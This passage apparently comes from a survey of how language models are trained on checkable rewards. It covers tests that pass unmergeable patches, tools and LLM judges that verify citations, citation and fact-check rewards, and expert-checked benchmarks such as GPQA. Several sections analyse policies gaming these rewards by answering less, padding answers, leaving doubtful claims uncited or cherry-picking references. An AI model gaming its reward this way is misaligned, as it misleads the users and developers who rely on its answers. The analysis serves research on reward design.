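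Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the code or did not properly fix the issue, so part of the gap consists of ordinary false positives. METR made the review more lenient by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests. But the study was strict in giving the agents a single attempt, since human programmers usually revise a patch after feedback. METR suggests that better instructions might fix many of the problems, and newer models may also do better.

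The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had *failed* the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that many tests reject correct fixes, but the sample is small, and OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject some correct fix, while the maintainers judged whether a particular patch was good enough to merge. A patch that fails for using the wrong function name may also have other faults.

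Tests can also miss changes that serve no purpose. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found 2,717 unneeded edits in 6,724 patches that had passed their tests. When the researchers removed all these edits at once, 99.8% of the patches still passed. A reward based only on the tests is therefore almost always the same with or without them, although a maintainer would have to read every one.

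## Checking whether a cited source supports a claim

A factual answer has no test suite to run, but if it cites sources, a person or a program can compare its claims with them. Saying that a citation "checks out" can mean five different things. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series, which approximates a function near a point, is a finite sum of terms. The cited online calculus textbook defines the series as an infinite sum.

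| Question | Taylor series example | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Yes | A program, with a person for doubtful cases |
| Does the link open? | Yes | A program |
| Is the source on the topic? | Yes | A judge, human or model |
| Does it support the claim? | No | A judge who compares the two texts |
| Is the claim true? | No | Other evidence, often an expert |

A claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. For example, a Taylor series is infinite, but a page about sourdough would not support that statement. A claim can also match a source that is wrong. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which describes software for checking scientific papers, points out that language models readily cite papers that journals have retracted for fabrication. A program can check citations against the Retraction Watch database, which has 60,000 or more entries, but most errors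 in published work never lead to a retraction.

### Whether the source exists and the link opens

A program can quickly and cheaply check whether a reference exists by looking it up in databases of published work. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) presents a tool that runs offline on a laptop in seconds, and *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports scanning conference papers for about $0.04 each. But a failed search does not prove that a reference is invented, because the program may have misread the title in a PDF or the database may not cover the journal.

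Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, matched 95.1% of 111 million references on the first attempt. They then removed non-academic sources and re-read badly extracted titles, which cut the unmatched share from 4.9% to 1.54%, and searched Google Scholar for the rest. They counted as invented only the rise in the unmatched rate above its level before language models became common. By August 2025, this rise ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a biology preprint site, to 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences.

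Skipping these steps can give a very misleading figure. In *The 17% Gap*, İlter (2026) reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys of AI research could not be traced to any source, but he attributed 78.5% of these cases to errors in reading the text.

Existing tools also flag many sound references. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references from three documents, after checking each reference by hand. The tools caught between 18 and 32 of the 33 faulty references, but also flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 sound ones. The tool that caught 32 faulty references flagged 36 sound ones.

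How likely a flag is to be correct also depends on how common fake references are. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested their own system on two sets of references. In the first, 41% of the references were fake, mostly because the researchers had altered real ones, and 94.7% of the system's flags were correct. In the second, taken from real manuscripts, 14% were fake and only 74.9% of the flags were correct. With unchanged error rates, the lower share of fakes alone would have reduced the figure to about 80%. The rest of the drop came mainly from the system flagging real references slightly more often.

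If only 0.5% of references were invented, about one flag in twelve would be correct at the error rates from the second set. The result was similar in *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, where manual checks confirmed that 30 of 464 suspicious references were invented. Invented references are far more common in the raw output of language models than in published papers. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) measured a rate of 56.7% in open models after post-training, although a third of the questions had no correct citation. A flag is therefore more likely to be correct on a model's raw output than on a published paper.

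Links are easier to test, since a program can request the page and read the reply. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that 5 to 18% of the links from ten models and agents did not open. To separate dead pages from invented addresses, they searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted a link as invented if the archive had no copy, which was the case for 3 to 13% of all the links. They call these rates lower bounds, but a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented.

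Some sites, including many academic publishers, block automated requests with a "403" error. When Rao and colleagues opened such pages in a browser, 99.7% were live, so a program that treats every error as a broken link will reject many good citations. If the only goal is to avoid broken links, giving the model the link checker may be simpler than training it on the checker's results. When GPT-5.1 could test its own links while answering, the share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, although the checker could not classify another 19.7%.

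### Splitting an answer into claims and citations

To check support, a program first has to work out which claim each citation belongs to. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, do this with a parser, a program that analyses the structure of a text, so this step needs no language model:

1. The parser tidies the text and removes blocks of code, which may contain things that look like citations.
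2. It finds the citations, whether they are links, footnotes or numbers, and merges duplicates.
3. It splits the text into sentences and treats each one as a claim.
4. It assigns each citation to its own sentence and to any uncited sentences before it in the same passage.
5. Another program downloads the cited pages, and a judge compares each claim with its source.

The fourth step reflects how people and models often write, but it involves guessing which sentences a link is meant to support. Suppose an answer explains in two sentences what a Taylor series is, then says in a third when Brook Taylor published the idea, and ends with a link to his biography. The parser pairs the link with each of the three sentences. If the biography contains only the date, the first two sentences fail the check, although the writer may not have meant the link to cover them. Assigning the link only to the third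 sentence would avoid this mistake but leave the other two unchecked.

A sentence can also contain several facts, so with a pass-or-fail label, one wrong date fails a sentence that is otherwise accurate. Conversely, a single claim can need two sources. If an answer says that a town's population doubled and cites one census for each year, neither census supports the claim alone, so both claim-source pairs fail.

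Some checks allow for partial support. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had a language model label medical claims as fully supported, partially supported or neither, based on a quotation from the source. Two people labelled 70 of the same claim-quotation pairs and disagreed with the model 14 times between them. In nine of these cases, the person chose full support and the model's label was partial support. Leung and colleagues asked for a yes or no, but some of their models answered 0.5. The researchers counted that as a pass, though a stricter rule would have counted it as a fail.

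The judge may also see a different page from the one the policy read, because the site may have changed it, removed it or put it behind a paywall. Onweller and colleagues shortened each page to 5,000 characters for the topic check. They do not mention a limit for the support check, but the same limit there would make the judge reject any claim whose evidence comes after the first 5,000 characters. Saving the text the policy retrieved would avoid most of these errors.

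A sentence with no citation in or after it produces no claim-source pair to check, so it cannot fail. If the reward is the share of pairs that pass, a policy can raise it by leaving doubtful claims uncited. Preventing this requires a separate judgment about which claims need citations.

### Eight language models as judges

Leung and colleagues tested how well different language models judge whether a cited source is on the same topic as a claim and whether it supports the claim. They started with one long generated report containing overviews of 25 subjects, from Amtrak to traditional Bhutanese music. They altered about 60% of the cited claims in one or more of 19 ways, such as changing a date, swapping cause and effect or linking to an unrelated page. A parser extracted 624 claim-citation pairs, and asking both questions about each pair gave 1,248 decisions.

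Six language models voted on every decision. A human reviewer then checked all the votes and settled the 378 decisions on which the models disagreed. In the final labels, 79.3% of the sources are relevant but only 18.4% of the claims have support.

The researchers compared eight judges with these labels. They report F1, which combines precision and recall into one score, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

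$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of decisions on which the judge matches the label, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given the rates of "pass" among the judge's decisions and among the labels. Correcting for chance matters because a judge that rejected every claim would match the label on 81.6% of the support decisions, but its kappa would be 0. The cost column shows each judge's cost as a multiple of the cheapest judge's, converted from the published logarithmic index.

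| Judge | Relative cost | Relevance F1 | Relevance $\kappa$ | Support F1 | Support $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.523 | 0.649 | 0.590 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.461 | 0.724 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.580 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.343 | 0.708 | 0.632 |
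| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.463 | 0.670 | 0.615 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 0.750 | 0.701 |

More expensive judges were not reliably better. GPT-5-mini had the best relevance scores at about a twentieth of the cost of Claude Opus 4.6. Opus had the best support scores, but the confidence intervals for support F1 all overlap, so the judges' ranking on support may be due to chance.

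Judges with similar F1 scores can make opposite kinds of mistake. The next table shows how often each judge returned "pass" and how often it was wrong about whether the source supported the claim. The percentages are approximate because they are reconstructed from the published F1 and kappa scores and the share of passes in the final labels.

| Judge | Sources passed as relevant (labels: 79%) | Claims passed as supported (labels: 18%) | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
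|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 12% | 47% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 23% | 19% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71% | 16% | 33% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72% | 26% | 18% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 23% | 20% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 12% | 45% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 14% | 37% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 15% | 32% | 3% |

All eight judges were too strict about relevance, probably in part because the prompt asked whether the source provides "supporting information" as well as whether it covers the topic. A judge could therefore mark the calculus textbook as irrelevant for contradicting the claim.

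When judging whether a source supported a claim, five judges were too strict and three were too lenient. Leung and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that judges reject good citations. This is true of the strict judges, but GPT-5.4-mini wrongly accepted about 71 claims and wrongly rejected only 21.

The better choice depends on how developers use the labels. For rejection sampling, where precision matters most, Opus looks safer than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, because about 84% of the claims Opus accepted had support, compared with 65% for Flash Lite. Flash Lite has a slightly higher Youden's J (0.71 against 0.65), but the gap is small for a test with only about 115 supported claims.

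Two of the judges, GPT-5-mini and Opus, had also voted on the labels. On the full set, GPT-5-mini came first on relevance and Opus came first on support. The 378 disputed decisions offer a fairer comparison because a person settled them. On these, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance with an F1 of 0.832, but Opus fell to 0.672 on support, behind GPT-5.4-mini at 0.780. Opus's lead on the full set may therefore be partly due to its votes on the labels.

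The benchmark is also a single document full of deliberate errors, which may differ from the errors a policy makes naturally. The judges rejected at least about 86% of the altered claims for every kind of change, including the subtlest. About 40% of the claims were left unaltered, yet only 18.4% of the pairs have support, which is harder to explain. Either the original overviews cited their sources badly, or the downloaded pages lacked evidence that was there when the overviews were written.

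Judges agree with people more closely in some other settings. In *Verifiable by Construction*, where the judge saw a short quotation instead of a whole page, kappa was 0.86 with one annotator and 0.81 with the other. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) checks whether the laws and cases cited in Chinese legal reports exist, are described accurately and apply to the point being made. It reports a kappa of 0.82 between its judge and an expert. These figures come from different tasks and samples, so they do not show that the judges themselves were better.

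### How support changes with the number of searches

Onweller and colleagues used their parser to compare 14 models that search the web and write cited reports. For 12 of the models, more than 94% of the links worked. The cited sources supported a much smaller share of the claims, from 24% to 77%. They then varied how many tool calls, such as web searches, two of the models could make.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims with support | Claude Opus 4.6, claims with support |
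|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Opus. The paper's headline figure of "42%" is the average of the two. Over the same range, at least 92% of the links worked and at least 92% of the sources were on topic, so checking only links and relevance would have missed the decline. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when combining many sources. The evidence is limited to two models and relies on an LLM judge, and the table has no margins of error.

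The result does not mean that searching less produces better answers. *LifeSearch* (2026) compared 12 systems on everyday research tasks and found that systems that took more steps tended to score higher overall (rank correlation 0.76). *SciExplore* (2026) reports a similar pattern for scientific questions. Both papers compare different systems, so the ones that search more may simply be stronger. The studies also measure different things. A report with 58 supported claims out of 100 has a lower support rate than one with 8 out of 10, but it may be much more informative.

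### The same judge on different answers

As with any verifier, how far developers can trust a judge's verdicts depends on the share of claims that are supported. The table shows this for a judge that accepts 80% of supported claims and 10% of unsupported ones, roughly as Claude Haiku 4.5 did. It covers two sets of 1,000 claims, one with 18.4% supported, as in the benchmark, and one with 79.3% supported. The 79.3% figure is the benchmark's rate for relevance, not support, but it is close to what Onweller and colleagues measured for both models with two tool calls.

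| Outcome | 184 of 1,000 claims supported | 793 of 1,000 claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, accepted | 147 | 634 |
| Unsupported, accepted | 82 | 21 |
| Supported, rejected | 37 | 159 |
| Unsupported, rejected | 734 | 186 |
| **Acceptances that are right** | **64%** | **97%** |
| **Rejections that are right** | **95%** | **54%** |

In the first case, precision is 147/(147 + 82), or 64%, so more than a third of the accepted claims lack support. In the second case, precision rises to 97%, but almost half of the rejections are wrong. If developers use these labels to pair accepted answers with rejected ones for preference training, many of the rejected answers will contain citations that support their claims.

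Human writing is closer to the second case. *sciwrite-lint* cites a review of 15 studies of published papers, which found that about 14.5% of quotations and citations misreport their source. A judge tested on a benchmark full of planted errors may therefore look unreliable when it accepts a claim, but on well-sourced answers most of its mistakes will be rejections of supported claims. Developers with a limited budget for human review can use this to decide which of the judge's decisions to recheck. In the first case, rechecking the 229 accepted claims would find 82 of the judge's 119 mistakes. In the second, rechecking the 345 rejected claims would find 159 of 180.

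## Training models on citation and fact checks

Developers began training language models on checked sources before the term RLVR existed, and at first people did the checking. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to search the web, copy extracts from pages and write answers that cite them. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

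Contractors compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, spending an average of ten minutes on each. In the full procedure, they judged how trustworthy the sources were, marked each claim for support and relevance, compared the answers on several criteria and then chose the better one overall. They only had to judge whether a reliable reference or common knowledge backed a claim, not whether the claim was true. For most of the project, they could skip every step before the overall choice in 90% of comparisons.

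WebGPT used only the raters' overall choice between two answers for training. It fitted a reward model to about 16,000 of these choices, counting a tie as half a win for each answer. Training the reward model to predict some of the other annotations as well did not significantly improve its accuracy. WebGPT therefore learned from preference labels, although its raters could see the sources. Its best version generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred these answers to those written by human demonstrators 56% of the time.

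### Support labels in GopherCite

GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, made the rater's job easier by giving a word-for-word quote with each answer. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, asked raters for three labels:

- **Plausible:** the answer is a reasonable, on-topic reply to the question.
- **Supported:** the quote is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true. An answer the rater knows to be false does not qualify.
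- **Preferred:** the rater would choose this answer over the other one, with ties allowed.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on answers that were both plausible and supported, which is rejection sampling with a human verifier. They then trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs, using the average of two losses:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(L_{\text{preferred}} + L_{\text{supported and plausible}}\right)$$

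The second loss also trained the reward model to predict whether a single answer was both supported and plausible. But the reward was the preference score, so the support labels influenced it only through the parameters that the two predictions shared.

Raters judged the best answers supported and plausible on 80% of 115 short factual questions and 67% of 121 ELI5 questions. The system could reply "I don't know" whenever the reward model's score fell below a threshold. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, the figures rose to about 90% and 80%. For every 100 factual questions, abstaining on 30 therefore removed about 13 of the 20 bad answers and 17 of the 80 good ones.

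Menick and colleagues noted that a supported answer can still be false. The quoted document may be wrong or may describe a fictional world, and a quote from a reputable source can be misleading. GopherCite also treated every page that Google returned as reliable. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, its answers were no more truthful than before.

WebGPT did better than GPT-3 on that test, and Nakano and colleagues attribute the improvement to Bing's filtering and to their instructions about reliable sources. But it still sometimes relied on bad sources. For example, when asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, it answered that wishes can come true "by the power of thought".

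### Rewarding the share of supported claims

More recent projects have replaced the raters with programs that split an answer into claims and look for evidence. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train Llama-3.1-8B, which answered from memory without searching or citing sources. The checker is a faster version of VeriScore. One language model extracts the claims, a program searches Google for each, and a language model judges whether the results support it. Running these steps in parallel cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds, making the checker fast enough to use during reinforcement learning.

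An answer in the wrong format scores −1. Any other answer scores

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[y \succ y_{\text{ref}}]$$

where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. The first term is therefore close to the share of claims with support. The second rewards detail, with the logarithm making each extra claim worth less than the one before. The last term adds $\mu$ if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, which discourages irrelevant answers.

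An answer with nine supported claims and one contradicted claim has a first term of 9/11, or 0.818. In the paper's main model, $\lambda$ is 0 and $\mu$ is 0.1, so the total is 0.918 if the answer wins the comparison and 0.818 if it does not. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.01 would add 0.023. If the policy dropped the contradicted claim, the first term would rise to 9/10.

The researchers tried several combinations of the terms. GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with the untrained model's to produce the win rates below. All figures are averages over six benchmarks.

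| Reward terms | Claims with support (%) | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Support | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Support, detail ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Support, comparison (main model) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
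| All three ($\lambda$ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Without the comparison term, the policy wrote more true claims and fewer false ones, but GPT-4o judged its answers to be worse. The policy had learned to include true but less relevant statements. In an early experiment, it answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he is an immigration attorney and then listing correct facts about immigration law.

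The main model roughly halved the number of unsupported claims while adding detail. Ordinary fine-tuning on the best-scoring answers reached 55.9% support and lost six supported claims per answer. Adding DPO raised support to 67.8%, almost as high as the main model's, but the win rate fell to 37.8%. The benchmarks all test long factual answers, so they do not show whether skills such as programming suffered. The researchers did not have people check the results because, they say, it would have been too expensive.

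### Failing an answer for a single contradiction

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a simpler reward:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verifier finds no contradiction with the retrieved documents} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Before training, a program searches Google and stores up to ten web pages for each prompt. During training, it retrieves the eight passages most relevant to the policy's answer. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then checks the whole answer against the passages at once, which is two to four times as fast as checking claims separately.

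The answer with nine supported claims and one contradicted claim scores 0. The next table compares the two rewards on other answers, assuming the checkers make no mistakes and leaving out the detail and comparison terms.

| Answer | Share-of-support reward, $F/(T+1)$ | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| 9 supported claims, 1 contradicted | 0.818 | 0 |
| 9 supported claims, 1 with no evidence either way | 0.818 | 1 |
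| 9 supported claims | 0.900 | 1 |
| 29 supported claims, 1 contradicted | 0.935 | 0 |
| 1 supported claim | 0.500 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 1 |

VeriScore and the binary reward treat missing evidence differently. VeriScore gives a claim no credit unless the search results support it, so a true but obscure claim lowers the score. The binary reward doesn't penalize such a claim, but it also doesn't penalize false claims that the stored pages don't mention.

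Chen, Asai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO. The table below gives the results for the larger one, which has 8 billion parameters. "Chat" is the score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the quality of general answers. The last column is the average over ten benchmarks of instruction-following, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

| Training | Wrong claims, long answers (%) | Wrong short answers (%) | Chat | General ability |
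|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Fine-tuning on best-scoring answers | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| RL, LLM judge of overall quality | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| RL, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| RL, binary reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Training with the judge of overall quality made long answers less accurate, which fits the evidence that unchecked preferences reward things other than accuracy. The binary reward reduced errors the most and barely changed general ability. On the smaller model, it cut wrong claims from 66.2% to 37.7%, while general ability fell from 58.7 to 58.2.

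On a test that asks for biographies, training cut the average answer from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). So almost all the claims that training removed were wrong or unsupported. On PopQA, a set of short-answer questions about mostly obscure facts, the published rates imply that correct answers fell from about 20 to 18 per 100 questions, while wrong ones fell from 71 to 27. The policy declined to answer most of the rest. When it had to guess, it was as accurate as before, so training had not erased the facts.

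The comparison with VeriScore may be uneven, however. Chen, Asai and colleagues' description of that baseline doesn't mention the comparison term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues needed to keep answers relevant. Chen, Asai and colleagues also say they stopped training when any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which partly explains why the binary policy's scores on those benchmarks fell so little. But the VeriScore policy in their table had lost 23% on the chat benchmark, so they may not have applied the same rule to it.

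### A replication with mixed results

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested both rewards as baselines for their own method. They scored answers with an F1 that combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims relative to an expected number, so a policy cannot score well just by writing less.

| Starting model | Before training | Share-of-support reward | Binary reward |
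|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Both rewards clearly helped Llama but did almost nothing for the two smaller Qwen models, which the original study of the binary reward used. The stricter metric does not easily explain this, because F1 should rise substantially if the policy keeps its correct claims and drops most of the wrong ones, as it did with biographies in the original study. Luo and colleagues measured an F1 of 39.9 before training and 40.1 after on biographies with Qwen3-8B. They trained on different prompts, and researchers often tune a baseline less than their own method. Still, the large gains on Qwen3 are less certain than the original results suggest.

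Both rewards also give a whole answer one score. If the answer with nine supported claims is the best in its group, GRPO makes the contradicted claim more likely along with the other nine. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, address this by tracing each fact in the model's reasoning back to the tokens that express it. If $A$ is the advantage of the whole answer, the tokens for one fact receive

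$$(1-w)A + w\,r\,|A|$$

where $r$ runs from −1 for a contradicted fact to 1 for a supported one, and $w$ estimates how reliable the verdict is. To set $w$, the program removes the most relevant evidence and checks the fact again. A verdict that hardly changes probably did not depend on the evidence, so it gets a low weight. With $A = 1$ and $w = 0.8$, a contradicted fact receives 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and a fully supported one still receives 1. Xie and colleagues report better factual accuracy in models with 3 billion parameters.

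### Rewards that also check citations

The models in those experiments don't cite sources. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) gave their models a set of documents with each question and rewarded correct answers, correct citations and justified refusals. A statement earns 0.5 if it contains a known correct answer. If it does, a language model trained to judge whether one text implies another checks the citations. The statement gains another 0.5 if the cited documents support it and loses 0.5 if they don't. A correct statement with a bad citation therefore scores 0, the same as a wrong statement.

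Training began with 300 questions that the documents could answer, then continued with 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable. The model received a reward of up to 1 for answering an unanswerable question with a reply that closely matched a standard refusal, and an extra 0.5 for attempting to answer an answerable one.

The researchers averaged three scores, for correct answers, justified refusals and good citations. GRPO raised this average by 11.5 points for models that reason before answering and by 7.0 for models that do not. But on one dataset, Qwen3-4B without reasoning fell from 62.5 to 51.3 on correct answers, and its overall average also fell. Llama-3.1-8B without reasoning went from attempting only 1 to 4% of questions before training to attempting all of them afterwards, including those it should have refused.

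This method needs an answer key. Instead of writing one, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ATTRICITE*, use citations that scientists have already made. Their program removes the citation from a passage in a published paper. The model being trained, Qwen3-4B, then has five actions to search the database Semantic Scholar, inspect papers and select one. The reward is 1 if it selects the paper the author cited and 0 otherwise. Because the model can choose only from search results, it cannot invent a reference.

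Training on just 350 passages raised accuracy on 299 newer ones from 49.4% to 59.8%, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 14.5 points for the gain. Most of the improvement came from better searching:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Cited paper appeared in the search results | 58.6% | 68.1% |
| Policy selected it when it appeared | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Overall accuracy (product of the two) | 49.4% | 59.8% |

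The policy had trained only on computer science, but its accuracy on biomedical passages also rose, from 42.9% to 54.1%. The experiment did not include a model fine-tuned on successful searches, so it does not show that reinforcement learning was necessary.

The label records which paper an author cited rather than which papers would support the passage. Suppose an author writes that language models often invent references and cites one of several studies that found this. If the policy selects another study that supports the sentence equally well, it scores 0. These systematic false negatives may teach the policy to guess which of several suitable papers authors usually cite, perhaps the best known. False positives are also possible, since some published citations do not support the claims attached to them, and the policy earns a reward for reproducing those citations. Choi and colleagues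 present their reward as a measure of finding the intended source and leave support to a separate check.

### Scoring higher without answering better

A policy can sometimes raise these scores by saying less. The binary reward is the most exposed, since every extra claim is another chance to fail. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of contradicting the documents, an answer with ten claims would pass 60% of the time and one with thirty only 21%. What holds the policy back is mainly the KL penalty. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that with a penalty of 0.001 the policy could drift into short, uninformative answers, and that 0.003 prevented this. (Their main 8-billion-parameter run used 0.001 but stopped early.)

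The share-of-support reward gives less reason to be brief. Its denominator includes an extra 1 to avoid division by zero, so an answer whose only claim is supported scores 0.5, while an answer with nine claims, all supported, scores 0.9. That may help explain why answers gained detail even when support was the only term in the reward. With AttriCite, a policy gains nothing by saying less, because it scores 0 if it selects no paper.

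A more serious weakness of the share-of-support reward is that a policy can raise its score by replacing a doubtful detail with something general and true, or by adding easy facts around it. For example, adding twenty supported claims to the answer with one contradiction raises its first term from 0.818 to 0.935 without correcting the mistake. The comparison term limits this. An accurate answer with nine claims already scores 0.9, so padding can add at most 0.1, and the policy would lose the same amount if the padding made it lose the comparison.

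Under the binary reward, the safest claim is one that the stored pages do not mention. The policy does not seem to have relied on this, because the tests counted unsupported claims as errors and these errors fell sharply. Padding an accurate answer has no direct benefit, since the answer already gets the maximum score. But when Chen, Asai and colleagues instead rewarded the share of claims without a contradiction, the policy produced true statements that were less relevant.

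Several of these rewards therefore depend on a judgment of overall quality to keep answers useful. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further by combining its fact check with an ordinary preference reward model and a penalty for excessive length.

Cherry-picked sources are a risk mainly when the model being trained chooses its own evidence. Nakano and colleagues warned that WebGPT's training encouraged it to pick references that raters would find convincing, even if those references misrepresented the evidence as a whole. A reward based only on whether the cited page supports the claim would have the same problem, because almost any claim has a web page that supports it. Sim and colleagues limit the choice by supplying the documents, and Choi and colleagues do so by accepting only one paper.

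The policy does not choose the evidence for either fact-checking reward, but the evidence can still be one-sided. For the binary reward, the program searches for pages using an existing answer to the prompt, taken from a collection of conversations with OpenAI models. If that answer contains a misconception, the search may return pages that repeat it, and a correct answer would then fail for contradicting them.

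## Science questions with expert-checked answers

Fact checks based on web pages can repeat a misconception that the pages share. Experts can instead settle the answer in advance. One expert writes a question with a single short answer, and others confirm the answer. A program then grades a model's attempts by comparing them with this answer key. The experts do their work once per question, however many times the model attempts it during training.

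To grade multiple-choice questions, a program only has to compare letters. For short written answers, it also has to recognise equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5. A bigger problem is whether the answer key is right. The two best-known question sets, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, dealt with this very differently.

### GPQA

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) contains 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. David Rein and colleagues recruited people who held or were pursuing PhDs to write questions that an outsider could not answer with a search engine. Each question then went through four steps:

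1. Another expert in the field answered it and commented on it.
2. The writer revised it.
3. A second expert answered the revised version.
4. Three skilled people from other fields tried to answer it, with unrestricted access to the web.

The non-experts spent more than half an hour per question on average and got 34% right, where guessing would give 25%. The expert validators matched the question writer's answer 65% of the time. Rein and colleagues then read the validators' explanations and found that in about a quarter of the mismatches the validator had clearly made a mistake. Counting those as agreement raises the agreement rate to 65 + 0.25 × 35, or about 74%. The other 26% is a mix of bad questions and expert mistakes that nobody could identify.

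Most developers use a smaller set, GPQA Diamond, which *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes as a standard test for leading models. Most non-experts got each of its 198 questions wrong. Either both experts got the question right, or one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake.

Rein and colleagues paid almost $100 an hour on average and spent about $120,000 in total, not counting Rein's own salary. This paid for roughly two hours of work per question. The total comes to about $600 per question if divided among the Diamond questions alone.

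Faulty questions can get through even this procedure. One physics question asks for the Kraus operators of a quantum state, but only a quantum channel, a process that changes states, has them. The first expert did not object to the wording, admitted a careless mistake and accepted the writer's answer, adding that a solver could have found it by elimination. The second expert pointed out the faulty wording, but only after the single round of revision.

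Such faults are probably rare in Diamond. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* with 96.3%, so its answers differ from the key on only about seven questions. (The experts' 65% is not a fair comparison, because it covers all the questions collected, including those later filtered out because experts missed the key.) *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical model of question difficulty to flag suspicious keys in six of 165 GPQA questions. On these, the stronger models tended to choose the same "wrong" option. That could mean that the key is wrong or that the option is wrong but convincing, and only a specialist can tell which. A high score doesn't prove that the keys are right either, because a model may have seen them in training or learned to predict the mistakes that question writers make.

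### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and harder set that covers many more subjects. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organised it and offered a $500,000 prize pool to attract good questions.

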